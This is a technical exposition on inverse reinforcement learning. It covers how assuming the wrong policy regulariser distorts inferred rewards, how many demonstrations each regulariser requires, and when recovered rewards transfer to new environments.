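So far we have assumed that the observer knows which penalty the demonstrator subtracts from its reward, but in practice the observer has to guess. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) notes that inferring a reward requires knowing the true relationship between reward and policy, called the model of behaviour. A wrong guess often goes unnoticed because the inferred reward still reproduces the behaviour, but the wrong guess changes the size of the inferred preferences and sometimes their direction.

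### Three readings of one policy

Suppose a demonstrator with one state and two actions takes the better action with probability p. Each regulariser turns p into a different reward gap:

| Assumed regulariser | Formula for the gap | p = 0.75 | p = 0.88 | p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy, β = 1 | log(p/(1 − p)) | 1.10 | 1.99 | 4.60 |
| Tsallis, q = 1/2, τ = 1 | 1/√(1 − p) − 1/√p | 0.85 | 1.82 | 8.99 |
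| Half the squared norm | 2p − 1 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.98 |

Part of the disagreement is a matter of units, because "strength one" has no common meaning across regularisers. Jeon and colleagues write Tsallis entropy as the average of

k/(q − 1) · (1 − π(a|s)^(q−1)).

They state this for q above 1, but it also works for q = 1/2, where k = 1 gives the version in the table. For q = 2, the table uses k = 1/2, which makes the penalty half the squared norm and the gap 0.50 at p = 0.75. Using k = 1 instead doubles the penalty and raises the gap to 1.00.

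Rescaling the rewards cannot make the rows agree, however, because the ratio between the gaps changes with p. The entropy gap is 2.2 times the squared-norm gap at p = 0.75 and 4.7 times at p = 0.99. Near even odds, all three formulas are almost linear, so assuming the wrong regulariser mostly just rescales the inferred reward gap. As one action becomes rare, the gaps inferred under different regularisers diverge.

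### Errors in both directions

An entropy demonstrator with a true gap of 2 takes the better action 88% of the time, and an observer who assumes the squared norm infers a gap of 0.76. The opposite mistake inflates the gap:

| True gap | Entropy demonstrator, read with the squared norm | Squared-norm demonstrator, read with entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 1.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.42 | 2.94 |
| 2 | 0.76 | no finite value |
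| 4 | 0.96 | no finite value |

The middle column stays below 1, the gap at which a squared-norm demonstrator would drop the worse action.

These errors matter once the rewards change. Suppose the reward for the worse action rises by 1 for the entropy demonstrator with a gap of 2. The true gap falls to 1, and the demonstrator still takes the originally better action 73% of the time. The observer who inferred a gap of 0.76 calculates a new gap of −0.24 and predicts 38%, wrongly expecting the demonstrator to take the other action more often.

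Once the squared-norm demonstrator stops choosing the worse action, no finite reward explains its behaviour under entropy. With a finite record, the estimated reward gap between the two actions depends on how the analyst smooths the counts. If the demonstrator chose the better action 100 times and the worse one never, adding one to each count gives a gap of 4.6, while adding a half gives 5.3. If it chose the better action 10,000 times and the worse one never, adding one to each count gives 9.2.

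Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, suggest that most sensible algorithms would treat an unused action as one with a low but positive probability. This is reasonable if the observer only wants to know which action is best. It doesn't help the observer estimate the size of the gap, which depends on how low that probability is.

### More than one state

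With one state and two actions, these three regularisers always agree on which action is better. With several states, they can disagree about which behaviour earns more reward. In the example with states A and B and γ = 1/2, suppose the demonstrator leaves A with probability 0.4 and stays in B with probability 0.99. The gradient formula gives one feasible reward for each regulariser:

| | (A, stay) | (A, move) | (B, stay) | (B, move) |
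|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy π | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Reward t under entropy | −0.51 | −0.92 | −0.01 | −4.61 |
| Reward t under half the squared norm | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.50 | −0.48 |

When the penalties are ignored, the two readings rank plans that start in A differently. Under the entropy reading, staying in A forever has a return of −1.02, while moving to B and remaining there has a return of −0.93. Under the squared-norm reading, the same plans have returns of 0.68 and 0.64. An agent that maximised the inferred reward would therefore move to B under the entropy reading and stay in A under the squared-norm reading. Shaping changes both plans' returns by the same amount, so it cannot reconcile the two rankings, and neither can rescaling.

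The readings differ because each regulariser gives a different bonus for randomness. The demonstrator randomises much more in A than in B, so the bonus accounts for part of its preference for A. Under entropy, the bonus per step in A exceeds the bonus in B by 1.5 times the gap between log-probabilities in A. Under the squared norm, the excess is 1.2 times the corresponding gap. An observer who assumes entropy therefore attributes more of the demonstrator's time in A to the bonus and less to the reward.

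The rewards inferred under the two regularisers would generally agree up to shaping only by coincidence. Shaping covers only n of the nk dimensions, so n(k − 1) equations would have to hold. They do hold if the demonstrator chooses uniformly at random in every state, because both inferred rewards are then constant.

### Entropy of the policy or of the occupancy measure

Two observers can both assume "entropy" and still mean different things. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour point out that their framework also covers the entropy of the whole occupancy measure, with the penalty f(μ) = β Σ μ(s,a) log μ(s,a). This penalty rewards an agent for spreading its time over states as well as over actions. Its gradient is β(log μ(s,a) + 1), and since μ(s,a) = ν(s)π(a|s), where ν(s) is the share of time in state s, the feasible rewards are

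r(s,a) = β log π(a|s) + β log ν(s) + a shaping term.

The constant β drops out because it is a shaping term. The new term β log ν(s) usually does not, because a function of the state alone is a shaping term only in special cases, such as when there is a single state.

Suppose that from A the demonstrator is equally likely to stay or move to B, and that from B it stays with probability 3/4. It spends 5/7 of its time in A and 2/7 in B, so with β = 1 the extra term is −0.34 in A and −1.25 in B. If the analyst assumes policy entropy, the inferred reward for moving to B and remaining there is 0.41 higher than for staying in A forever. Under occupancy entropy it is 0.51 lower, because the analyst explains the visits to B partly by the bonus for going to rarely visited states.

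With a penalty on the policy, the best choice in each state doesn't depend on the initial distribution, but with occupancy entropy it generally does, because the starting point affects which states are rarely visited. An observer who can restart the demonstrator in different states could therefore tell which of the two regularisers it uses.

### Unknown strength

An observer may know the form of the penalty but not its strength. Multiplying both the reward and the penalty by the same positive number does not change behaviour in any environment. Under entropy, odds of 3 to 1 between two actions imply a gap of 1.10 if β = 1 and 2.20 if β = 2. If β is unknown, the observer therefore cannot determine the reward's scale or the shaping term.

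Assuming the wrong β is harmless if the observer only needs to rank policies or to predict future behaviour using the same assumed β. It is a problem if the observer wants to combine the inferred reward with one in known units, such as money, or to compare how strongly two people care about something.

Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume a known temperature, but state that their guarantees still hold if it is wrong, with an additional error proportional to the demonstrator's suboptimality. This error is very small when the assumed temperature is close to the true one. With a gap of 2 and a true β of 1, the demonstrator falls short of the optimum by 0.002 if the observer assumes β = 1.1, and by 0.008 if the observer assumes β = 1.2.

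All this holds only if the regularisation strength is the same in every state. If the demonstrator is more careful in some states than in others, assuming a single β can reverse the inferred preferences. In the coin-toss example, a β of 1 in A and 3 in B changes the advantage of moving to B from 0.41 to −0.17.

### General results on wrong behavioural models

Skalse and Abate asked which mistakes about the demonstrator's behaviour leave the inferred reward good enough. They compared models in which the demonstrator is optimal, entropy-regularised or Boltzmann-rational. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator chooses an action with a probability that grows exponentially with the return from taking it and then behaving optimally, with no regularisation penalty.

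If the inferred reward must rank all policies as the true reward does, an analyst using the entropy model can be wrong only about the weight on the entropy term, and one using the Boltzmann model only about the temperature. If the inferred reward only needs to have the same optimal policies as the true reward, the Boltzmann model works for any demonstrator that takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. With the optimality model, any mistake about the demonstrator can make the inferred reward wrong by either standard.

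Boltzmann rationality and entropy regularisation both produce softmax policies, but assuming one in place of the other can change which action the analyst infers is optimal. In the example where the demonstrator stays in A with probability 0.6, an observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality concludes that staying is optimal, because it is the more frequent choice. An observer who assumes entropy regularisation concludes that moving is optimal once the entropy bonus is removed.

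The theorem on the entropy model allows the wrong weight to depend on the reward, so it is consistent with the one-state example, where a wrong regulariser acts like a wrong weight that varies with the gap. The theorem also extends to other steep regularisers. A lemma by Skalse and Abate shows that a model tolerates exactly the mistakes that amount to replacing the true reward with an equivalent one. With a steep regulariser, equivalent rewards differ only by shaping, which doesn't change behaviour, and by scale, which acts like a change of weight. Each steep regulariser therefore tolerates only a wrong weight.

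These results classify an inferred reward as right or wrong but don't measure how wrong it is. To measure the error, Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, remove shaping from the inferred and true rewards, scale each remainder to length 1 and take half the distance between them. A value of 0 means that the two rewards rank all policies identically, and 1 means that they rank them in opposite order.

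By this measure, assuming the wrong regulariser does little harm in the two-state examples if the observer uses only policy penalties. The entropy and squared-norm readings differ on whether to leave A, but they are only 0.02 apart because the two plans are almost equally good under both. But for the coin-toss policy, the policy-entropy and occupancy-entropy readings are 0.31 apart.

The error can be much larger in the worst case. Skalse and Abate proved that for any continuous behavioural model, two almost identical policies can come from rewards with nearly opposite rankings. For instance, an entropy-regularised demonstrator with a gap of 0.01 between two actions takes the better one 50.25% of the time, so a tiny error in the observed policy can reverse the inferred preference. Skalse and Abate acknowledge in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*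 (2024) that the proof relies on rewards very close to zero, which may be unlikely in practice. Requiring a minimum size for the reward doesn't rule out the problem, because a large reward can consist almost entirely of shaping.

They also proved that an arbitrarily small mistake in the discount factor or the transition law can lead to a distance of at least 0.5, because shaping depends on both. A shaping term for γ = 0.90 equals a shaping term for γ = 0.91 plus 0.01·E[η(s′)], and this remainder can be arbitrarily large because the potential η can be. The problem affects every regulariser, since shaping never changes a regularised policy. An analyst who can rule out very large potentials in advance would avoid the largest errors.

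Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reached a more hopeful conclusion. They too constructed small deviations that cause very large errors, but their construction changes the demonstrator's behaviour at exactly the actions in the record, which they consider unlikely in practice. They then proved that the expected squared error in the reward parameters is at most

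(2/c) · average KL divergence between the true and the assumed policy,

where c measures how sharply the logarithm of each action probability curves as the parameters change. Under this condition, a better behavioural model gives a tighter bound on the error.

The condition excludes the squared-norm demonstrator, whose policy stops changing once the gap exceeds 1. Even for entropy, c shrinks towards zero as the allowed gaps grow, so the bound is most useful when preferences are moderate and every action is reasonably common. Skalse and Abate also object that the bound assumes a unique best-fitting reward, which reward shaping usually prevents.

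### Can behaviour reveal the regulariser?

The analyst usually can't detect a wrong regulariser from behaviour in a single environment. If the policy uses every action, the gradient formula gives a reward that fits it under any differentiable convex regulariser. The wrong regulariser therefore fits the behaviour as well as the right one, and more data from the same environment doesn't help. An action with probability exactly zero would rule out all steep regularisers, but the analyst can't distinguish zero from a very small probability with finite data.

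An analyst who already knows something about the reward can use it to test the regulariser. If the reward depends only on the state, for example, t must be the sum of a function of the state and a shaping term. These sums span at most 2n − 1 dimensions, because both parts include the constants. Most policies would fail this test under the wrong regulariser.

A second environment can take the place of such knowledge. Suppose the same demonstrator, with the same reward and penalty, acts under transition laws P₀ and P₁ and uses every action in both. Let μ₀ and μ₁ be its occupancy measures and U₀ and U₁ the two spaces of shaping terms. The reward must lie in both ∇f(μ₀) + U₀ and ∇f(μ₁) + U₁, which is possible exactly when

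∇f(μ₀) − ∇f(μ₁) lies in U₀ + U₁.

This space also has at most 2n − 1 dimensions, because both shaping spaces contain the constants. The right regulariser must therefore satisfy at least nk − 2n + 1 equations, or 73 with 36 states and four actions. The observer doesn't need to know the strength, because multiplying f by a constant doesn't affect whether the difference lies in U₀ + U₁.

To see the test at work, take an entropy demonstrator with β = 1 and the reward (0, 0, 1, 0), which pays 1 for choosing "stay" in B. In the second environment, the effects of the two actions in B are swapped. The demonstrator now chooses "stay" in B with probability 0.67 instead of 0.79, and in A with probability 0.43 instead of 0.41. With two states and two actions there is one equation to check. The quantity

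−5r(A,stay) + 3r(A,move) + r(B,stay) + r(B,move)

is unaffected by shaping in either environment, so the rewards inferred from the two policies must agree on it:

| Assumed regulariser | Original environment | Swapped environment |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Tsallis, q = 1/2 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| Half the squared norm | 0.53 | 0.50 |

Only entropy passes, and it also gives the true value of 1. But the differences are so small that an observer would need more than 100,000 visits to each state in each environment to reject the squared norm at two standard errors.

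If the environments are identical, the demonstrator behaves identically in them and every regulariser passes the test. Symmetries can make the test uninformative even when the environments differ. If the swap takes place in A instead, where this reward treats both actions alike, the demonstrator simply exchanges its two probabilities in A and all three regularisers pass. A failed test also doesn't show which assumption was wrong, since the reward might have changed between environments or the observer might have the wrong discount factor.

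### How people depart from softmax

Skalse and Abate cite a 2021 paper by Orsini and colleagues that found detectable differences between human data and data generated from the standard models. They also cite a large behavioural literature suggesting that people discount the future hyperbolically, not exponentially, and are often sensitive to risk. Hyperbolic discounting and risk sensitivity concern how people value future and uncertain outcomes, so replacing entropy with another convex penalty on the policy would not account for them.

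Simulations suggest that such mistakes seriously impair reward inference. *Human irrationality* (2021) compares inference that uses the correct model of an irrational demonstrator with inference that always assumes Boltzmann rationality. In random decision problems and a driving environment, assuming the wrong model did far more harm than the irrationality itself. In one gridworld, for example, a short-sighted agent walks to a nearby reward because it cannot see a more distant one. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality concludes that the nearby reward is not much smaller than the distant one.

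Hong and colleagues report milder results in gridworlds and the video game Lunar Lander, where small errors in the behavioural model did not lead to large errors in the inferred reward. This held both for simulated biases and for a bias they derived from human demonstrations.

According to *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025), Armstrong and Mindermann showed in 2018 that it is generally impossible to infer both the reward and the behavioural model from a demonstrator's behaviour. The analyst must therefore either assume a behavioural model or learn one from additional data.

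## How many demonstrations does each regulariser demand?

The identification results above assume that the observer knows the demonstrator's exact policy. A finite set of demonstrations gives only an estimate, and an action that never appears in it has an estimated probability of zero, even if a steep regulariser guarantees that its true probability is positive. The number of demonstrations needed therefore depends on how rarely the demonstrator takes its worst actions, which varies greatly between regularisers.

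### Waiting for a rare action

In the earlier case of one state and two actions whose rewards differ by 10, the worse action has probability p. If the choices are independent, that action takes 1/p choices on average to appear, and the probability that it has not appeared after N choices is (1 − p)ᴺ.

| Regulariser | Probability p | Average wait | Choices for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|
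| Entropy, β = 1 | 0.000045 | 22,000 | 66,000 |
| Tsallis, q = 1/2, τ = 1 | 0.0083 | 121 | 361 |
| Half the squared norm | 0 | never appears | never appears |

Even if the demonstrator never picks the worse action, the observer can put a lower limit on the gap. After 1,000 demonstrations of the better action, the observer can be 95% confident that p, the probability of the worse action, is below 0.003. The gap is then at least 5.8 under entropy, 17 under the Tsallis penalty and 0.99 under the squared norm. After 100,000 such demonstrations, the limit rises to about 180 under the Tsallis penalty but only to 10.4 under entropy.

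With several states, the relevant gap is in return rather than reward, and it can be much larger than any single reward. Suppose one action leads permanently to a state with a reward of 1 per step and the other to a state with a reward of −1 per step, with γ = 0.9. The returns then differ by 18. An entropy-regularised demonstrator takes the worse action about once every 66 million times it faces this choice, compared with once every 361 times under the Tsallis penalty.

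### From sampling error to an error in the gap

Seeing the action once is not enough to estimate the gap accurately. After N choices, the observed frequency of the worse action has variance p(1 − p)/N. When this error is small, we can convert it into an error in the gap by multiplying by the slope of the gap as a function of p. The variance of the estimated gap is therefore approximately

(slope)² · p(1 − p)/N.

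Under entropy with β = 1, the gap is log((1 − p)/p) and its slope is −1/(p(1 − p)), so the variance is

1/(N p(1 − p)) = (2 + e^gap + e^(−gap))/N,

which grows exponentially with the gap. No unbiased estimator can do better in large samples, because this is the Cramér–Rao bound.

Under the Tsallis penalty, the gap is 1/√p − 1/√(1 − p). For small p, its slope is about −1/(2p^(3/2)), which gives a variance of about 1/(4Np²). Since 1/√p is then close to the gap plus 1, the variance is roughly

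(gap + 1)⁴/(4N),

so for large gaps it grows as the fourth power.

When the regulariser is half the squared norm, the gap is 1 − 2p as long as it is below 1, and the variance of its estimate is (1 − gap²)/N. The next table shows how many choices the observer needs for a standard error of 0.1.

| Gap | Entropy, β = 1 | Tsallis, q = 1/2, τ = 1 | Half the squared norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 430 | 270 | 75 |
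| 2 | 950 | 2,100 | no number is enough |
| 5 | 15,000 | 32,000 | no number is enough |
| 10 | 2.2 million | 360,000 | no number is enough |
| 20 | 49 billion | 4.9 million | no number is enough |

Entropy needs fewer choices than the Tsallis penalty for gaps between about 1 and 7, and more for larger gaps. Under the Tsallis penalty, the worse action appears more often, but each appearance gives less information about the gap. At a gap of 10, a standard error of 0.1 takes about 3,000 appearances under the Tsallis penalty and 100 under entropy, but the worse action appears 180 times as often under the Tsallis penalty. The squared norm needs the least data of the three for gaps below 1.

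Rescaling the Tsallis penalty does not remove this difference. Setting τ to √2 makes the Tsallis demonstrator respond to small gaps exactly as the entropy demonstrator does. The learner then needs about 21,000 Tsallis choices at a gap of 5 and 210,000 at a gap of 10, so entropy still requires fewer choices at a gap of 5 and more at a gap of 10.

The strength of the penalty can matter as much as its form. With β = 5, an entropy-regularised demonstrator facing a gap of 10 takes the worse action 12% of the time, and the observer needs 24,000 choices instead of 2.2 million.

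### Small suboptimality and small reward error

An algorithm for inverse reinforcement learning usually looks for a reward under which the demonstrator is close to optimal. In their 2024 paper, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour ask whether such a reward must also be close to the true one. Let d be the Euclidean distance between the true and the inferred reward after removing the part of their difference that shaping can explain, and let ε be the demonstrator's suboptimality under the inferred reward. They prove that

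(σ/2) d² ≤ ε ≤ d²/(2η)

for two positive constants η and σ. The regulariser must be steep and strongly convex, its gradient must change at a limited rate away from the boundary, and every policy must spend some minimum share of time in every state.

The right-hand inequality means that similar rewards lead to similar behaviour. The left-hand one implies d ≤ √(2ε/σ), which lets an observer reason from behaviour back to the reward. If σ is tiny, the demonstrator can be almost optimal under a reward far from the true one. For example, suppose the true gap is 10 and the observer infers 12. Under the inferred reward, the entropy demonstrator falls short of the optimum by only 0.00005. The Tsallis demonstrator falls short by 0.0025, about 50 times as much, so the mistake is easier to detect.

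To bound σ from below, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour first find a probability that no action can fall below. Let R be the largest absolute reward, T = 1/(1 − γ) the effective horizon and τ the weight on either penalty. The minimum is

exp(−2RT/τ)/k^(1+T) for entropy, and

1/((2R/τ + 3√k)T)² for the Tsallis penalty.

With two actions, R = τ = 1 and T = 10, the minimum is about one in a trillion under entropy and one in 3,900 under the Tsallis penalty.

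A corollary applies these results to a reward learned from two demonstrators in sufficiently different environments. It states that an agent trained on this reward in any other environment loses at most a constant times the demonstrators' suboptimality ε. Many factors in the constant are the same for both regularisers. What remains is k^T · exp(2RT/τ) for entropy and 2√2 · T³(2R/τ + 3√k)³ for the Tsallis penalty. With two actions and R = τ = 1, these factors are:

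| Effective horizon T | Entropy | Tsallis, q = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 220 | 5,500 |
| 5 | 700,000 | 86,000 |
| 10 | 500 billion | 690,000 |

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour conclude that a transferable reward is easier to recover under the Tsallis penalty. The corollary doesn't prove this, because both constants are upper bounds and either could be far above the smallest constant that works. At T = 2, the bounds even favour entropy. They acknowledge that their conditions are worst-case sufficient conditions and leave better constants to future work. For large gaps, the two-action calculation is stronger evidence for their conclusion because it gives the actual variance, but it favours entropy for gaps between about 1 and 7.

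The paper also proves that, for rewards whose absolute values sum to at most 1, the number of demonstrations per environment sufficient to reach suboptimality ε grows as 1/ε², up to logarithmic factors. Since d is at most proportional to √ε, halving the guaranteed reward error requires about sixteen times as many demonstrations.

### What fails without steepness

The left-hand inequality requires a steep regulariser. Without steepness, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour can still show that similar rewards lead to similar performance, but not that a nearly optimal demonstrator implies a nearly correct reward. For any regulariser, an agent that is optimal for the inferred reward loses at most 2d under the true one. The converse fails for the squared norm. For example, if the true gap is 10 and the inferred gap is 12, the demonstrator is exactly optimal under the inferred reward even though the two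 rewards differ.

They therefore expect similar guarantees to be hard to obtain without regularisation unless the observer restricts the class of rewards or makes specific assumptions about the feasible reward sets. The same difficulty arises under a squared-norm penalty once the demonstrator stops using an action. While both actions remain in use, however, if the true and inferred gaps are both below 1 and differ by δ, the suboptimality is δ²/4, however close the gaps are to 1. Under entropy, the factor corresponding to 1/4 shrinks exponentially as the gap grows.

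### Faster rates under entropy

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 reduce the required sample sizes, but only for entropy-regularised demonstrators. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* studies rewards that are weighted sums of known features. Its min-max estimator uses the average features in the recorded trajectories to choose the weights that minimise the demonstrator's suboptimality. The squared error in the weights falls as 1/N, where N is the number of trajectories, and the proof does not require the demonstrator to visit every state.

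This is compatible with a variance that grows exponentially with the gap, because the paper weights each direction of error by the curvature of the optimal regularised return. That curvature is large where a change in reward would visibly change behaviour. In the two-action example with β = 1, the curvature is p(1 − p), and multiplying it by the variance 1/(Np(1 − p)) gives 1/N for every gap. An estimated reward can therefore have a small error by this measure and still be far off for a rare action.

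The gap also affects the minimum sample size for the guarantee, because that minimum is inversely proportional to the smallest curvature. A gap of 10 contributes a factor of 22,000. Villin and colleagues' analysis of several environments has a similar requirement. Their error bound applies only once the record contains enough information about the part of the reward it is least informative about, and the required amount grows with the fourth power of the horizon.

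*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* also compares the min-max estimator with maximum likelihood, which chooses the reward that makes the recorded actions most probable. The two are equivalent with unlimited data, and also with finite data if transitions are deterministic. In the deterministic case, a lower bound shows that no estimator can improve on the 1/N rate by more than logarithmic factors. When transitions are random, the average features also depend on the chance outcomes of the demonstrator's actions, which can make the min-max estimator less accurate. Maximum likelihood accounts for this randomness, but its optimisation problem is generally not convex. It is still unknown whether any algorithm for this case is both statistically optimal and fast to compute.

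In *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025) estimate the policy by penalised maximum likelihood, take its logarithm and use least squares to select one reward from the shaping class. Their data come from one long trajectory whose dependence on its starting point fades over time. If the true policy belongs to a class described by finitely many parameters, the squared reward error falls as 1/N, up to logarithmic factors. It falls more slowly for less restricted policies. For example, the rate is about 1/√N when states are four-dimensional and returns are twice smoothly differentiable, and a lower bound shows that this is the best possible rate up to logarithmic factors.

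They assume that every candidate policy gives each action at least some minimum probability α, but their general bound depends on α only through powers of log(1/α). Under entropy, log(1/α) grows only linearly with the largest gap, so the bound is polynomial in the gap. The improvement again comes from the measure of error, which weights each state-action pair by how often the demonstrator visits it, so an action with probability 0.000045 adds almost nothing to the total error.

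*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) reduces the problem to standard prediction tasks. A classifier estimates the policy, and a series of regressions turns the logarithm of that estimate into a reward that satisfies a chosen normalisation. When the regression model is adequate, the typical error falls as 1/√N, but the classifier's contribution is multiplied by 1/√p, where p is now a lower limit on all action probabilities. When p is 0.000045, this factor is about 150. According to the paper, the bound can therefore be large for nearly deterministic demonstrators. Belomestny and colleagues' proof converts policy error to reward error with only a logarithmic factor, so a sharper analysis might remove much of the 1/√p factor.

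The paper also suggests clipping estimated probabilities away from zero to keep their logarithms stable. But with two actions and a minimum probability of 0.001, clipping caps the inferred gap at 6.9, so true gaps of 10 and 20 would usually produce the same estimate.

Its experiments compare the new method, which uses transitions from all actions, with DeepPQR, an earlier algorithm that learns part of the reward only from transitions that follow a reference action with known reward. With 2,500 trajectories, raising the number of actions from 5 to 40 made the reference action rarer and reduced the number of such transitions from about 6,400 to 800. DeepPQR's mean squared reward error rose above 4, while the new method's stayed below 0.5.

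van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2025), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, derive confidence intervals for quantities that depend on the reward, such as the difference in value between two policies. The intervals narrow as 1/√N, even with flexible machine-learning estimates of the policy and the transition law. Their theory also assumes a positive minimum for all action probabilities, which excludes sparse policies.

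### Estimation with other regularisers

*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* names other regularisers as a natural next step. Maximum likelihood is hard to use with regularisers that allow zero probabilities. Suppose a demonstrator with a squared-norm regulariser has a true gap of 0.9 and takes the worse action 5% of the time. Any candidate gap of 1 or more gives that action probability zero, so the log-likelihood is minus infinity if the action appears even once in the demonstrations. Candidates of 1.2 and 1,000 then score the same, although 1.2 is much closer to the true gap.

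*Fenchel-Young Estimators of Perturbed Utility Models* (2026) addresses this problem for one-step choices with general convex penalties. A Fenchel–Young loss is the suboptimality of the observed choice frequencies under the candidate reward. With the squared norm as the penalty, this loss is always finite, so it measures how badly each candidate fits. In the example, it is 0.0125 for a gap of 1.2 and about 50 for a gap of 1,000. But if the worse action never appears, the loss is zero for every gap of 1 or more.

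The 2024 constants for the Tsallis penalty appear to be the only finite-sample guarantees for recovering rewards from sequential behaviour under a regulariser other than entropy. *Perturbed utility Markovian traffic equilibrium* (2026) replaces entropy with a general convex penalty in a model of travellers choosing their route one road at a time, but it studies the resulting traffic equilibrium and how to compute it. Related route-choice models already predict zero traffic on roads with low enough utility.

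## Does the recovered reward predict behaviour in a new environment?

Even with unlimited data, demonstrations under a steep regulariser determine the reward only up to shaping. Rewards that differ only by shaping lead to the same behaviour in the original environment, but they can lead to different behaviour once the transition law changes. This matters because the main reason to recover a reward is to predict what the demonstrator would do in a new environment.

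### Shaping under a changed transition law

Suppose an observer recovers the true reward plus a shaping term for the demonstrator's transition law P₀, and then trains an agent under another law P. The shaping term splits into two parts:

η − γP₀η = (η − γPη) + γ(P − P₀)η.

The part in brackets is a shaping term for the new law, so it does not change the agent's behaviour. The remainder is a real bonus or penalty on each action. It equals γ times the amount by which the change of law raises the expected potential of the next state.

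In the two-state example with γ = 1/2, shaping the reward (0, 0, 1, 0) with η(A) = 0 and η(B) = −2 gives (0, 1, 0, −2). Agents trained on these two rewards behave identically in the original environment. If the two actions in A swap effects, so that "stay" leads to B, the potential after "stay" falls from 0 to −2 and the potential after "move" rises from −2 to 0. The shaped reward therefore acts like the true one with an extra −1 for "stay" in A and an extra +1 for "move". With an entropy penalty and β = 1, an agent trained on the true reward in the new environment goes from A to B 59% of the time, while one trained on the shaped reward does so only 13% of the time.

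### Exact transfer requires the reward up to a constant

A reward transfers exactly to a new environment if it leads to the same optimal behaviour there as the true reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023) showed that, under a steep, strictly convex regulariser, every feasible reward transfers exactly if and only if every feasible reward differs from the true one by a constant. Here, transfer must hold for all transition laws in some neighbourhood of the demonstrator's law, however small, and for any level of the safety caps.

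Adding a constant to the reward changes no behaviour in any environment, which proves one direction. For the other, steepness implies that a reward predicts behaviour under a law P only if it differs from the true reward by a shaping term for P. If the reward predicts behaviour under all nearby laws, the difference must be a shaping term for every one of them. It is therefore enough to find two nearby laws whose only common shaping terms are constants.

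The proof first constructs two laws that need not be close to the demonstrator's. With the states arranged in a row, the first action under one law leaves the agent where it is and the second moves it one state along. The other law swaps the two actions. The only shaping terms these laws share are constant. Mixing a little of each law separately into the demonstrator's law gives two laws close to it with the same property. This works for all but finitely many mixing weights, because the determinant that decides whether the property holds is a polynomial in the weight.

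Since the shaping terms span n dimensions, one demonstrator is never enough for this kind of transfer when there is more than one state and the observer has no prior knowledge of the reward. With prior knowledge, one demonstrator can be enough. In the 2023 gridworld test by Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, restricting non-zero rewards to the boundary cells made the reward identifiable from a single demonstrator. Knowing that the reward depends only on the state can also be enough to identify it up to a constant.

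### Two demonstrators with one reward

Another solution is to watch two demonstrators who have the same reward but act in different environments. Cao and colleagues showed in 2021 that this can identify the reward up to a constant, under a condition that was hard to check. Rolland and colleagues replaced it with an equivalent condition on the rank of a matrix.

Each policy determines the reward up to the demonstrator's value function, so

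r = t₁ + (E − γP₁)v₁ and r = t₂ + (E − γP₂)v₂,

where t₁ and t₂ are the gradient rewards computed from the two policies (β log π₁ and β log π₂ under entropy). Subtracting one equation from the other eliminates r:

(E − γP₁)v₁ − (E − γP₂)v₂ = t₂ − t₁.

The observer knows everything here except v₁ and v₂, which makes nk linear equations in 2n unknowns. Adding the same constant to both value functions leaves the equations unchanged, so the best the observer can hope for is to determine everything else. This happens exactly when

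rank [E − γP₁, E − γP₂] = 2n − 1.

If the rank is lower, some non-constant vector is a shaping term for both laws, and adding it to the reward changes neither policy. The condition is therefore necessary as well as sufficient. Rolland and colleagues derived this condition for entropy, but it holds for every steep regulariser.

The original two-state environment and the version with swapped actions in A satisfy the condition, since the rank is 3. An observer who sees the demonstrator in both can rule out the shaped reward (0, 1, 0, −2), because in the second environment the demonstrator goes from A to B 59% of the time, rather than the 13% expected under that reward.

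The demonstrators can also differ in patience. Two demonstrators with different discount factors in the same environment identify the reward up to a constant exactly when constants are the only functions of the state whose expected next value is the same under every action. Under the same condition, one demonstrator is enough to identify a reward that depends only on the state. If one action always leaves the state unchanged, a reward that fits the behaviour at both discount factors also predicts behaviour at any third, even if the reward has not been identified. This follows from a more general result by Rolland and colleagues about actions whose transition matrices commute with those of all the other actions.

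In experiments, all 100 pairs of randomly generated environments with 18 states and 5 actions had the required rank of 35. Another experiment used a gridworld with 100 cells, where an action had a random outcome 20% of the time in one environment and 40% in the other. The recovered reward matched the true one up to a constant. These tests used the exact policies.

### Variables that the agent cannot influence

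Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of demonstrators is enough to identify the reward up to a constant if the state includes an exogenous variable. This is a variable, such as the weather, whose next value depends only on its present one.

Suppose we add a bonus for sunny days to the reward. The agent cannot change the weather, so every policy collects the same total bonus and the demonstrator's behaviour stays the same. This is true in every environment, whether sunny days are common or rare, so the bonus is a shaping term in all of them.

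But a hidden bonus for sunshine affects predictions only in environments where the agent can influence the weather. Rolland and colleagues therefore also give a weaker condition for transfer, which holds when a demonstrator in the new environment would reveal nothing more about the reward. A reward that fits two demonstrators predicts behaviour in a third environment if every shaping term common to the first two environments is also a shaping term for the third.

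They tested this condition in a gridworld with 400 states, each combining a position with a wind direction. The wind direction is drawn at random at each step, with different probabilities in each environment. The reward was never identifiable, but four demonstrators were enough for transfer to other wind distributions, and adding more gave no further information. They conjecture that the number needed depends on how many directions the wind can take.

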